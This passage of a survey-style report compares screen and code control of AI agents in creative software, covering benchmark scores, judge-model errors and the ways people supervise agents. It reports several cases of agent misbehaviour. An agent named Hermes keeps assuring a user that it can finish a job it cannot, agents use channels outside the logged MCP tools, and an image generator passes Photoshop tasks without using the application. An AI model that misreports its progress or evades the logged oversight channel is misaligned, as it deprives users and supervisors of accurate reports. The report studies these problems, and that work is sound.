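The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to repair the commands, and its score rose to 69.3%. They based the repairs on the checks that decide whether a task passes, so this score reflects nearly ideal commands for these particular tasks. Someone writing commands without seeing the checks would miss some of what agents need. Results for documents and spreadsheets got slightly worse after the repairs.

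Screen agents, by contrast, could reach any function, but they often got lost on the way or stopped too early. When asked for a four-page diagram in draw.io, they ran out of steps with most of it still missing, while code agents created the pages and shapes directly. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues spelled out the menus and the order of the steps for 176 tasks, GPT-5.4 worked about a fifth faster, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, so missing instructions had caused few of its failures.

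Its 84% in Godot looks surprisingly high next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 23% in Unity, but the Godot tasks were probably much simpler than the Unity projects, whose hidden tests cover 15 requirements on average. The Godot percentages are also consistent with a set of only 19 tasks.

Code agents may do much better when they can write their own scripts. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked without its own scripts and scored 24 points lower in code than on screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) let the same model combine the same collection of commands with shell commands and Python, and the gap was 5.8 points. The model completed 67.2% of 343 tasks in code and 73.0% on screen, taking 141 seconds per task in code and 622 on screen. The two papers can be compared only roughly, because their tasks differ and *OpenComputer* selected the 343 tasks that could be done in code.

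Photo editing may be an exception to the advantage of code. In *GoldiBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol judged the strength of an edit better when it worked on screen than when it used code, probably because on screen it saw the picture after every change.

A harness can also offer several channels and let the model choose. In *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), GPT-5.4 used such a harness for 28 Mac tasks that required the graphical interface. It completed 25 of them, making 50% of its calls through the accessibility tree, 29% through shell commands and 22% through the screen. The tasks involved Clock, Safari, Contacts and System Settings, whose buttons appear in the accessibility tree. An agent retouching a photograph would have to rely on the screen far more.

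### What companies are building

Companies are mostly adding ways for agents to work through code and keeping the screen for work those methods don't cover. Claude's computer use on the Mac tries connectors before using the screen. Unity has an official MCP server and a beta assistant in its editor, and Unreal Engine 5.8 has an experimental MCP plugin, according to Zhou, Yuan and colleagues.

Adobe announced a similar plan at its MAX conference on 10 November 2026. ChannelNews' *Adobe Brings ChatGPT and Other AI Agents Into Photoshop and Creative Cloud* reports that outside agents, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, will be able to change Photoshop, Illustrator and Premiere files on the user's computer through MCP. Adobe expects to start a private beta in early 2027. Its own assistant is already in beta in several of these applications. Its Firefly assistant is getting a Plan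 Mode, in which the user approves a plan before work begins.

TechRadar's *Adobe wants you to spend less time editing and more time creating* describes an executive demonstrating the idea on stage by having an outside agent turn a long podcast into short social media clips. This shows that the connection can work, but a prepared demonstration can't show how often it fails.

Adobe's chief technology officer, Ely Greenfield, told reporters that the company would open whatever it needed to, but that he couldn't yet say whether outside agents would get as much access as Adobe's own (Clubic, *« Vous restez notre client »*, 2026). If the connector leaves out a masking tool, for example, an agent will have to make the mask another way, switch to the screen or leave the job to the user. The results of *GUI vs. CLI* suggest that such gaps could matter more than the choice of model.

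Greenfield also argued that an agent needs a way to judge its own results. A coding agent can run tests, but whether a picture suits an advertising campaign depends on its style and the client's intent. Adobe's assistant can use the open document and the selected object as context. Greenfield has a commercial reason to stress the need for judgment, since he was explaining why customers would still want Adobe's own agent. However, his argument fits the evidence that agents seldom inspect their work.

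Local file access doesn't necessarily keep a project private, because the files stay on the user's computer but the model may run elsewhere. Adobe had not said whether it would process instructions locally or remotely, or what project data the model would receive, according to Clubic's *Adobe ouvre enfin Photoshop et Premiere à ChatGPT et Claude* (2026). A studio working on an unreleased film would want to know both before connecting an agent.

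### What a supervisor can watch, read and undo

None of the comparisons above measured how well a person could supervise the agents, so most claims about whether screen use or code is easier to oversee are based on reasoning about how the software works.

| | Screen channel | Code channel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching live | Pointer, menus and canvas are visible | Commands are visible if the harness shows them; the picture may change only later | Argument |
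| Reading the record | Screenshots, clicks and keystrokes | Exact changes, if the file is text or the tool logs its values | Tested on software checkers, not on supervisors |
| Editing the result | Depends on the tools the agent chose | Depends on the connector and how the agent used it | Adobe's promise for its future connector |
| Undoing it | The application's undo history | Version control, a backup or an undo function that the tool supports | Argument |

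Users can observe and interrupt command-line work, although *ClawGUI* (2026), which describes a system that mixes screen and code control, claims they can't. A harness can list each command before running it and let the user stop the agent between commands, and a game developer can keep the editor open to see the result. But a list of commands is hard to follow for someone who doesn't write code, and an illustrator would notice a misplaced shadow sooner on the canvas than in a list of coordinates. A faster agent also leaves less time to step in. The code agent in *OpenComputer* took under two and a half minutes per task on average.

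A text scene file gives the clearest record of a small change. If an agent moves a crate, for example, comparing the old and new files shows that a coordinate changed from 4 to 6, along with anything else that changed. A recording of an agent working through the screen shows the crate moving, but may not show a setting that changed in a closed panel.

*OpenComputer* provides some support for checking the file. Human annotators judged whether agents had succeeded at 120 tasks. A program that read the application's state matched their verdicts on 113 tasks, while a judge model that used screenshots and the agent's trace matched them on 95. Typical mistakes were tiny on screen, such as two values in one spreadsheet cell that belonged in separate cells. Because the judge was a model, the result doesn't show how many of these mistakes a person would miss.

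A log of connector calls may also be incomplete. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), agents on a programming task had MCP tools but could also use other means, and only 6 of 21 runs used the MCP tools exclusively. Telling agents to use only those tools didn't fix this, but removing the alternative did. If an agent in Photoshop can also run shell commands, its supervisor needs a record of those commands.

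Adobe says that layers, vectors and sequences in the result will stay editable. Deepa Subramaniam, an Adobe vice president, says in Hindustan Times' *Adobe turns to agentic AI and popular chatbots* that the user can "step in at any moment for hands-on control". Nobody outside Adobe can test this until the beta starts.

An editable file can still be awkward to edit. For example, an agent could darken a sky with an adjustment layer, whose strength the user can change later, or paint the darker colour onto a copy of the photograph in a separate layer, which has no such setting. Agents face this choice whether they use the screen or code, so the method alone doesn't determine how useful the file will be.

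*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues that command-line actions have larger consequences than clicks and are harder to reverse. One command can delete a folder of originals, and the application's undo button won't restore them. A screen agent usually leaves its steps in the undo history, although many programs discard that history when the file closes.

The argument is weaker for game projects, because many developers keep them in version control, which stores earlier versions of every file. The developer can move the crate back by restoring one line of the scene file, even weeks later, if someone saved a version before the agent started. If the developer has unsaved work in the same scene in the editor, saving the scene can overwrite the agent's change, and reloading it can discard the developer's unsaved work. Version control is less convenient for a Photoshop document, because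 it can restore the whole file but usually can't show which layer changed. A harness could save a copy of the document before each group of edits, so the user can open the two versions side by side.

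## How much professional editing do agents complete, and can the scores be trusted?

Three benchmarks from mid-2026 tested agents on complete jobs in professional software. The best agents finished about a fifth of the longer or harder jobs, and none of the jobs that involved moving work between several professional programs. All three benchmarks came out before GPT-6 Astra, so current agents may do better. The scores also contain errors, because programs that check files reject some correct work and models that judge pictures accept many edits that are too strong or too weak.

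### Three tests of complete jobs

The 600 tasks in *PSBench* come from official Photoshop tutorials and popular workflows. They cover work on the canvas, layers and filters at three levels of difficulty. A judge model checks whether the finished picture meets the request. Agent S3, a harness that lets a general model operate a computer, completed 18.09% of the difficult tasks.

*ProSoftArena* covers more kinds of work, with 456 tasks in 13 applications, from Photoshop and Illustrator to the statistics program R. Its five levels are a single operation, such as changing a photo's brightness; a complete task in one application; a workflow across several applications; open-ended creative work, such as designing a logo; and a project lasting weeks or months. The last level has no tasks yet. For the first three levels, scripts check the saved files and the state of the application. The best agent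 completed 20.6% of tasks within one application and no workflows across several.

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, June 2026) tested 18 agents on 386 standard tasks in 11 applications, including Blender and the video editor Kdenlive. (Another 152 tasks include a simulated user who intervenes.) About a third of the standard tasks need one operation, a third need two to four interdependent ones, and a third are long jobs modelled on real workflows. Scripts check the final project files. Kimi K2.6 scored highest, at 33.8%, and GPT-5.4 scored 31.6%.

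### Newer models and partial credit

Scores for general desktop work are much higher. In the timed test by Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.6% on ordinary desktop tasks in September. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks.

Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit for jobs it didn't finish. An agent that meets nine of a poster's ten requirements can score 90% without finishing the poster. In *BlenderWorld*, Astra's overall score was nearly twice its rate of full completion. GPT-5.6 Sol's 72.5% in Unity also includes partial credit. Full completion is the more useful measure for a client who wants a finished scene, while partial credit may be a better guide to how much work is left for a person.

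The three benchmarks of complete jobs report how often agents finish the whole job, but even these scores are hard to compare across tests. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the screen tasks in *GUI vs. CLI* and 31.6% of those in *DeskCraft*, so the choice of tasks can nearly halve a model's score. Astra's results on general desktop tasks therefore don't reliably predict its score in Photoshop.

Newer models would probably improve most on tasks with explicit instructions. When Yang and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 which tools and values to use for an edit, it completed 98.8% of the tasks on screen. The best agents in the January version of *ProSoftArena* completed fewer than half of its single operations.

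### Why success falls on harder jobs

Yang and colleagues cite a steeper fall in scores on *PSBench* than Agent S3's, from 69.9% on easy tasks to 0.0% on hard ones "without layers", but their main text doesn't name the agent. The figures may belong to a weaker system, in which case they don't conflict with Agent S3's 18.09% on hard tasks. If they are Agent S3's, all its successes on hard tasks must have involved layers, which would be odd because layers are part of what makes Photoshop difficult. The 18.09% is the safer figure for hard tasks as a whole.

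Part of the fall occurs because the instructions for 57% of the easy tasks state both the tool and its values, so an agent can pass by entering what it reads. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in the GIMP tasks of the original OSWorld, using published results for 94 agents. The agents completed 85% of the tasks that only required operating the interface, but 39% of the edits whose instructions named no tool. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so having to choose the tool may explain only some of the gap.

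Agents also did worse at creative work than averages across professions suggest. In the January version of *ProSoftArena*, with 436 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest scores, completing 45.9% of single operations and 24.4% of complete tasks in one application. It completed 53.2% of the business tasks, many of which an agent can do by writing a script in R, but only 10.7% of those in Photoshop and Illustrator, which would be 3 out of 28.

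Agents also did badly on the open-ended creative tasks. *ProSoftArena* compares their designs with those of human experts and describes many of the agents' results as incomplete or even shapeless.

The January version had only ten workflows across several applications. An agent that could complete a fifth of such workflows would still fail all ten about 11% of the time. But all 16 combinations of model and screen input failed all ten, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

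### How small errors add up

Long jobs are hard even for an agent that rarely makes mistakes. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the job, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 50-step job about 61% of the time, and at 98%, about 36%. To finish nine out of ten such jobs, it would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

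This calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, and that the agent never repairs its errors. An agent that made errors on 2% of steps but repaired half of those errors, without using extra steps or making new errors, would do as well as one that made errors on 1% and repaired none.

The *DeskCraft* results allow a rough check. The last column of the table shows how each agent would do on the long jobs at the error rate per step implied by its results on tasks with two to four operations.

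| Agent | Two to four operations | Average steps | Long jobs | Average steps | Long jobs predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.0% | 48.8 | 21.6% | 77.7 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.7% | 44.3 | 9.5% | 71.2 | 24% |

The prediction is close for Kimi but far too high for GPT-5.4. Something besides the extra steps evidently made long jobs harder for GPT-5.4, perhaps the need to keep to a plan or to use the several files these tasks supply. The comparison is rough because the step counts include failed runs and the mix of applications differs between levels.

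Giving an agent more steps helped only up to a point. Kimi's success rate rose from 17.0% with a limit of 25 steps to 34.3% with a limit of 100. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 300, Kimi completed 13 more tasks, all within 200 steps.

Agents often fail to repair mistakes because they don't notice them. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 122 genuine failures on web and general desktop tasks. In 29.5% of them, the decisive fault was repeating an action that had changed nothing. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page still showed no results. Planning errors caused 35.2% of the failures, and errors in carrying out a plan, such as clicking the wrong control, caused 13.9%.

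A harness could catch some of these loops by comparing consecutive screenshots, but it would need to allow for normal waiting, since the screen may hardly change while Blender renders a frame.

### One attempt or six

Wang and colleagues also ran Kimi K2.6 six times on a subset of the standard tasks. A single run succeeded on 28.7% of them, and at least one of the six runs succeeded on 45.6%. They report that the share of tasks on which every run succeeded fell as they added runs.

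If 28.7% is the average over the six runs, Kimi succeeded in all six on at most about 25% of the tasks. For every 100 tasks, the 600 runs would include about 172 successes. Kimi completed about 46 of those tasks at least once, which accounts for 46 successes. The other 126 could give at most 25 tasks the five further successes they needed.

The results also suggest that Kimi's failures weren't mostly random slips. Kimi failed more than half of the tasks in all six runs. If every task had had the same 28.7% chance of success on each run, it would have failed only 13% of them every time. On the tasks it completed at least once, it succeeded in about 63% of runs. So running the agent again is worthwhile for some tasks but probably useless for many others.

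Someone who ran the agent six times would also have to recognise the good result. A person could compare six versions of a poster fairly quickly, but checking six edits of a long video would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A judge model could choose instead, if it can tell good edits from bad ones.

### Can a judge model tell a good edit from a bad one?

Yang and colleagues tested the judging method used in *PSBench*, in which the judge model never sees the reference picture. On 60 tasks, five open vision-language models each judged the benchmark's correct result and versions of it in which the change was half or three times as strong.

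The judges passed 84% of the correct results, but they also passed 55% of the half-strength versions and 58% of the triple-strength ones. In one task, which asked for a picture to be flipped vertically, they passed the triple-strength version in 13 of 15 judgements even though its colours were ruined.

When the judges saw the reference picture, these wrong passes fell to 22% and 20%. A simple check that capped the colour difference from the reference passed 18% of the half-strength results and 5% of the triple-strength ones.

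The exaggerated pictures were artificial, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with real edits rendered by darktable. The judges passed 76% of the edits at half strength. Even when the exact values were in the instruction, GLM-5.3 passed 98% of the half-strength edits, the same rate as for the correct ones.

Stronger models judged better when they could see the target. The table shows the share of edits each judge passed in a larger test. An ideal judge would pass every exact result and nothing in the other columns.

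| Judge | Half strength | 1.5 times strength | One step missing | Exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 62% | 94% | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40% | 82% | 51% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 45% | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% | 21% | 37% | 100% |
| Human judgement | 15% | 27% | 24% | 80% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 judged edits about as accurately overall as people did. But some of the samples were small, with only 33 edits at 1.5 times the right strength and 15 exact results. In ordinary use, judges also have no target picture to compare the edit with.

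Even when agents' results were far from the target, with a colour difference (ΔE) above 6, the open judges accepted between 11% and 43% of them. Humans judged only 2% of these results acceptable.

Judge models can be much more reliable when the question is about a plain fact on the screen. In *CutVerse*, professional creators almost always agreed with the judge model on such questions.

A judge that sees only pictures also can't tell how an agent made an edit, which is how the image generator that never opened Photoshop could pass about five times as many of the hard *PSBench* tasks as Agent S3. A benchmark could prevent this by also checking the Photoshop document for the layers or settings that the task requires.

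### When a program rejects correct work

Scripts that check files avoid some of these problems, but they can be too strict or too loose. The supplement to *ProSoftArena* includes the script for a task in which the agent must draw a triangle in Illustrator. The script searches the saved file for a polygon with three corners. It would pass a page that had two failed attempts beside the triangle. If Illustrator had saved the triangle as a general path, which the file format also allows, the script would find no polygon and mark the task as failed.

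For Photoshop tasks, scripts in *ProSoftArena* compare the result with an expected image and pass the edit if the average squared difference between their pixels is below a set limit. This works well for a request to raise the brightness by a stated amount. It works less well for another of the benchmark's tasks, removing all the birds from a photo. A good edit could score badly if the agent filled the gaps with clouds that differ from those in the expected image, while leaving one small bird in the sky might hardly change the average.

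Dong and colleagues tried to measure how often benchmarks reject correct work. Their audit, published in July, covered 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, 57 from OSWorld and the rest from web benchmarks. Two models reviewed every run. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

The audit found that 15.3% of the recorded failures were not the agent's fault (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7%, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected its work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. OSWorld's rate was slightly higher, at 10 wrong verdicts out of 57. In eight of these, the agent had found a valid solution that the checker didn't recognise. One of the broken tasks was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

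These rates are uncertain because the reviewers often disagreed. Of the 104 recorded failures that everyone reviewed, individual reviewers judged between 7.7% and 20.2% to be wrongly scored. The two models also found fewer cases of rejected correct work without screenshots. One found 8 instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit can't show how many recorded successes were wrong. It also covered none of the creative benchmarks.

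### Which scores are too high, and which too low?

OSWorld scores are probably several points too low. If 14% of an agent's recorded failures were really successes, as in the audit, the correct score would be about 40% for an agent that scored 30%, and about 83% for one that scored 80%. The share probably varies between agents, because the faulty checks remain as agents improve and may then cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

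Some of OSWorld's image-editing tasks may be too easy to pass. Yang and colleagues found that when the task is to increase or decrease something, OSWorld checks only the direction of the change. An agent asked to brighten a photograph could therefore pass by making it almost white.

Agent S3's 18.09% in *PSBench* is probably too high, but not by as much as one might infer from the judge audit. If most of its failed edits had been half as strong as they should be, a judge like those in the audit would have passed more than half of them, and the score would have been far above 18%. So most of the failures must have been more obvious. The judges also rejected 16% of correct results, which would lower an agent's score. The audit used five open models, so it doesn't give the error rate of whichever model produced the published score.

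*ProSoftArena* may understate what the agents it tested can do. It limited them to 55 steps for a task in one application and 100 for a workflow across several, but in the January version experts needed as many as 82 and 109 steps. An agent that wasted a few steps could run out even with a good plan. The supplement says that agents could drag, but dragging isn't among the 13 mouse and keyboard actions it lists. If the list is complete, the general models had no direct way to draw many shapes or selections. Claude had its own controls, so the missing action may not have affected its leading score.

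The scores in *DeskCraft* could also be too low. A language model wrote the checking functions, and a person and a model then reviewed them. If these functions reject correct work as often as OSWorld's do, Kimi's 33.8% would rise to about 43%. But functions that look only for the requested changes can miss damage elsewhere in a project, such as a shifted clip or an unwanted effect, which would make the scores too high.

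All three benchmarks probably underestimate what current agents can do, whatever their scoring errors, because the models tested are older. It is hard to judge by how much, because even the newest models failed most *GoldiBench* tasks when they had to work out both which tools to use and in what amounts, as most real requests require.

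## How can a person steer an agent while it works?

A person can steer an agent by setting limits before it starts, editing its plan, stopping it or taking over the mouse while it works, and repairing the file afterwards. Most evidence on how people use these methods comes from programming, where experienced users focus on the beginning and end of a job and seldom watch the agent in between.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. The division into stages comes partly from the interview questions, because the researchers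 asked what developers did before, during and after a run.

In a graphical application, that work can be divided further into eight ways to supervise an agent. The last column gives rough estimates of attention because the interviews didn't measure it.

| Means | What the person sees | What they can change | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Settings and written instructions | Which files, tools and actions the agent may use | Some thought before each kind of job |
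| Plan review | A list of proposed steps | The steps, their order and their values | A few minutes of reading, before there is a picture to look at |
| Live watching | The canvas, the pointer or a log of commands | Nothing, until they step in | Constant |
| Interruption | A half-finished file | The instructions for the rest of the job | Working out what the agent has already done |
| Takeover | The application itself | Anything they can do by hand | Full, plus telling the agent what changed |
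| Approval prompt | One proposed action | Usually only yes or no | Small, but repeated |
| Question from the agent | The question, sometimes with options | The missing information | A break in other work, and a decision |
| Correction afterwards | The finished file | Whatever is still editable | Inspecting the result, then repairing it |

### Limits and plans

The developers' limits included lists of things an agent must never delete and an instruction file describing the project. One developer called that file the most important asset, while another used the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how an agent worked.

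Limits on an agent in an image editor vary in strength too. A written instruction to leave the original photograph alone works only if the model follows it. Locking the layer is more reliable, but an agent that controls the mouse can unlock it. It is safest to give the agent a copy and keep the original in a folder it can't open.

Reviewing a plan takes more effort, but it can catch a misunderstanding before the agent spends half an hour acting on it. The research prototype Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes plan review and most of the other means in the table. It works in a web browser, writes code and handles files. It wasn't built for image editors, but developers can connect other software to it through MCP.

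When a user gives Magentic-UI a task, a lead agent called the orchestrator first asks about anything unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language and assigns each step to an agent for browsing, coding or files. The user can rewrite the steps directly or type a request for changes, and nothing runs until they accept the plan. If the orchestrator later decides to change the plan, the user must approve the new version. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain language because it is easy to read, although a plan written as a program could include more complicated instructions.

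Plan Mode in Adobe's Firefly assistant lets the user edit the proposed workflow before approving it, according to Engadget's *Adobe Firefly AI Assistant can now take on recurring tasks for you*. Creative Bloq, reporting from Adobe's November conference, described this review as optional. Adobe (2026) describes the agent behind the assistant as a creative partner that works alongside creators and takes direction from them.

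A plan for a visual edit can be correct but give the user little information. For example, "Warm the photo, then darken the corners" includes no values. Adding values would help an experienced retoucher, who knows roughly what a given temperature setting does, but a beginner would need to see a preview. Several of the developers treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had done good work. This assumption is risky for code and riskier for pictures, because even when models choose the right tools, they often apply them at the wrong strength.

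Some developers got around the limits of written plans by writing the crucial piece of code themselves and letting the agent build on it. A photographer could do the same by editing one picture by hand and asking the agent to make the other forty match. This takes a few minutes, but it shows the agent how large each adjustment should be, which a written request usually leaves out.

### Watching, interrupting and taking over

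The developers rarely watched their agents in real time. When they looked at the log, they mostly skimmed it, and they relied on signs such as an unusually long run to notice problems. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had already divided their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly and that were easy to check afterwards. People may watch more in creative software, where they can follow the work on the canvas.

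Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with about 10 sessions' experience of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

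Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It also acknowledges that they may be giving the agent harder tasks, which need more help. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

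Stopping an agent is easier than correcting it. Two of the developers said that correcting an agent partway through was inefficient and unreliable, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. In an image editor, starting again can throw away good edits along with the bad one, unless someone saved a version before the bad edit.

A person can take over from the agent to make a correction directly instead of explaining it in words. In Magentic-UI, the agent's browser is part of the user's own window. When the user clicks in the browser, the agent gives up control immediately, and the user sees a request to tell the agent about any changes they make. They can then hand control back.

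Takeover would suit graphical work well, because a person with a mouse or pen can often easily draw the curved strokes that agents draw badly. The notice matters even more there than in a browser, because an agent that resumes after a takeover can see a new brush stroke in its next screenshot but may miss that the person also changed the brush's opacity or selected a different layer. The person must also know how to use the application, so takeover is least useful to the beginners who most need an agent.

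### Approving actions one at a time

Claude Code shows an approval prompt before every action by default, but many people turn this off. According to Anthropic, new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

People who keep the permission prompts approve most of them. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. At that rate, a user approves about 13 requests for each one they refuse. This doesn't by itself show that people approve carelessly, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, argued in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click OK every few steps won't keep them safe.

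Magentic-UI is designed to ask for the user's approval only before actions with lasting consequences. Its developers label each type of action by whether it can be undone. Scrolling never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. The effect of a click depends on the button, so a second language model judges whether that particular click needs approval.

If agents in other software behave like those Anthropic studied, such a system would rarely ask. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and almost half of them were in software engineering, so the share could be quite different in creative work.

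Sorting actions by reversibility also makes sense in an image editor. The agent should ask the user before overwriting the only copy of a photograph, but not before moving a slider on an adjustment layer. The second language model would need detailed knowledge of the application, because a button labelled OK could confirm either action. The guard also isn't meant to catch ugly edits, so it would let an agent tint every face orange if the user could undo it.

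### Agents that ask too little or too much

An agent can also ask for information. *DeskCraft*, the desktop benchmark by Wang and colleagues, tests this with 152 interactive tasks, in which the user gives further instructions while the agent works. These can come when the agent asks a question, after a set number of steps, or when the agent says it has finished, and a task can combine all three. For example, an agent making a concert poster might have to ask for the date, handle a change of venue after 20 steps, and enlarge the title after saying the poster is done.

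The agent receives each new message from the person at its next call to the model, marked as the highest-priority update. In the set-up for the Kimi models, the harness then keeps the message as a standing requirement unless a newer one replaces it, so that the person doesn't have to repeat a correction.

The model Kimi K2.5 played the user in these tests, and no people took part. It was given a personality, the current screenshot and a script of what to request next. It could move on to its next request even if the agent hadn't finished the last one, which a real client would be unlikely to do.

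GPT-5.4 did best, completing 27.6% of the interactive tasks, or about 42 of the 152. Kimi K2.6 completed 25.7%. None of the 18 agents completed an interactive task in Blender, although GPT-5.4 passed about half of the ordinary Blender tasks.

GPT-5.4's overall score on the interactive tasks was slightly lower than its 31.6% on the standard tasks. This doesn't show that dealing with a user made the work harder, because Wang and colleagues adapted the interactive tasks from the two harder levels of the standard set. GPT-5.4 would have scored about 25% on an equal mix of standard tasks from those two levels.

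Both leading agents did best when the user gave specific feedback on an existing result. They did worse when the user interrupted them partway through and they had to change plans, which fits the developers' complaints about redirecting agents. There were only 17 tasks of one kind and 21 of the other, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The agents scored lowest on the 32 tasks with missing information. They had a command for asking the user questions, and Kimi's instructions also told it to ask when a request was ambiguous. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely ask and commit to their first guess. The success rates support this only indirectly, and a count of the questions would be better evidence, because an agent can ask the right question and still get the edit wrong.

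The benchmark also doesn't measure how tiresome an agent would be to work with, because an agent passes if the final file is right, no matter how many questions it asked.

Creative Bloq's *I asked Nvidia RTX Spark's AI agent to run Blender for me* describes an October 2026 test by one journalist, who had never used Blender. The agent, Hermes, ran Qwen3.8 27B on a laptop and controlled Blender by writing Python scripts. It made the lighting in a barbershop scene warmer without trouble, and quickly changed the hair and eye colour of a model of a head.

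Adding clown make-up to the face went badly. After a long wait, Hermes produced a rough version, then asked for approval at almost every step, even for small changes such as lining up the painted mouth with the real one. The journalist gave up after about half an hour.

Hermes asked a much better question on another job. It had built a mouse with a long tail, but the tail was out of view, so it asked whether to move the camera. From this question, the user learned about a problem and a way to fix it. Hermes couldn't have worked out the answer itself, because it depended on what the user wanted the picture to show.

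The journalist also asked Hermes to put a character from one file into the barber's chair in another. Hermes spent about 25 minutes preparing, then estimated that the job would take 5 to 10 minutes. The journalist repeatedly checked that Hermes could do the job, and it promised that it could. After about an hour and a half, it still hadn't finished. This is one person's experience with a fairly small model, and more practised users might have given clearer instructions. But it shows that an agent can ask constantly about details and still not tell its user that the whole job is in trouble.

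Programming agents seem to ask questions more sensibly. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which was the most common reason. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed. None of the agents in *DeskCraft* used a Claude model, so it isn't clear whether the difference comes from the model, the product or the kind of work.

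### Correcting the finished file

The developers talked about reviewing the result more than any other form of oversight. They found it tiring because an agent produces a lot of code, which they understood less well than code they had written themselves. Each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else.

Many of them saved time by relying on automatic tests. When they trusted the tests, they assumed that code which passed was correct. A retoucher has no such tests for most of what matters in a portrait.

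How much work a correction takes depends on what the agent left behind. Undo is the simplest tool, but it usually reverses the latest step first, so undoing the twelfth of thirty edits also removes the eighteen after it. The history is also limited, to 50 steps by default in Photoshop, so if an agent makes many brush strokes, a person may be unable to undo back to the starting point.

Saved versions partly solve this, because the user can return to the last good stage of the plan and let the agent continue from there with better instructions. The developers' habit of restarting would then waste much less work.

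Layers let the user change one edit while keeping later ones, and make it easier to check a repair. If an agent puts its work on separate, clearly named layers and changes only the one called "vignette", the user can hide that layer in the old and new versions and confirm that everything else looks the same. Merging the edits into a single layer saves the agent no work and prevents the user from making this comparison.

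### Several agents, or none in view

People can start more agents than they can watch. Magentic-UI lets a user run several tasks at once and shows which ones are waiting for an answer. Mozannar and colleagues see running tasks in parallel as one of the main benefits of agents that are worse than people at a task, since many agents can make partial progress while the user finishes the jobs one by one. They say the main limit is the user's ability to manage all the agents. If each agent needs one minute of attention in every ten, ten agents take up all of a person's time.

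In April and May 2025, Mozannar and colleagues ran benchmark tests of how well the agents worked alone, with no user and every action approved automatically. With GPT-4o, Magentic-UI completed 72.2% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test of everyday websites. On GAIA, a set of research questions, it fell well short of the best systems, which scored up to 80%, but it matched the team's earlier, fully autonomous system. So adding ways for a user to supervise the agents didn't make them noticeably worse on their own. The researchers studied the user's contribution separately, with simulated users on GAIA and in sessions with real people.

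Adobe previewed always-on agents in November 2026. According to TV Technology's *Adobe Upgrades Creative Suite*, they take on recurring work, such as organising new files and checking their quality, and continue while the user is away. International Business Times' *Adobe Unveils Firefly AI Video Editor Upgrades at MAX 2026* (2026) reports that users will be able to follow the agents on a dashboard and review their work before approving it, and that the first beta is due in early 2027.

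In the demonstration Engadget saw, a user asked the assistant to sort footage as it arrived. The assistant proposed to organise the files, apply colour presets, clean up the sound and make backups, and the user approved this in Plan Mode. Creative Bloq describes an agent that drafts a restaurant's social media posts every week for the owner to approve.

When nobody is watching the agent work, the user supervises it by approving the plan at the start and reviewing the result at the end. That is probably enough for sorting footage, as long as the agent keeps the original files. A colour preset is riskier because the user approves it before all the footage has been shot, and a preset that suits the first day's outdoor shots may ruin the second day's interiors. It would help if the agent stopped to ask when new footage looked very different from the footage it had when the user approved the plan.

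### When is a question worth the interruption?

A simple calculation shows what an agent has to weigh. Let *p* be the chance that its guess is wrong, *r* the time needed to repair a wrong guess, and *q* the time that a question costs the user, including the time to get back to what they were doing. If the answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

*p* × *r* > *q*

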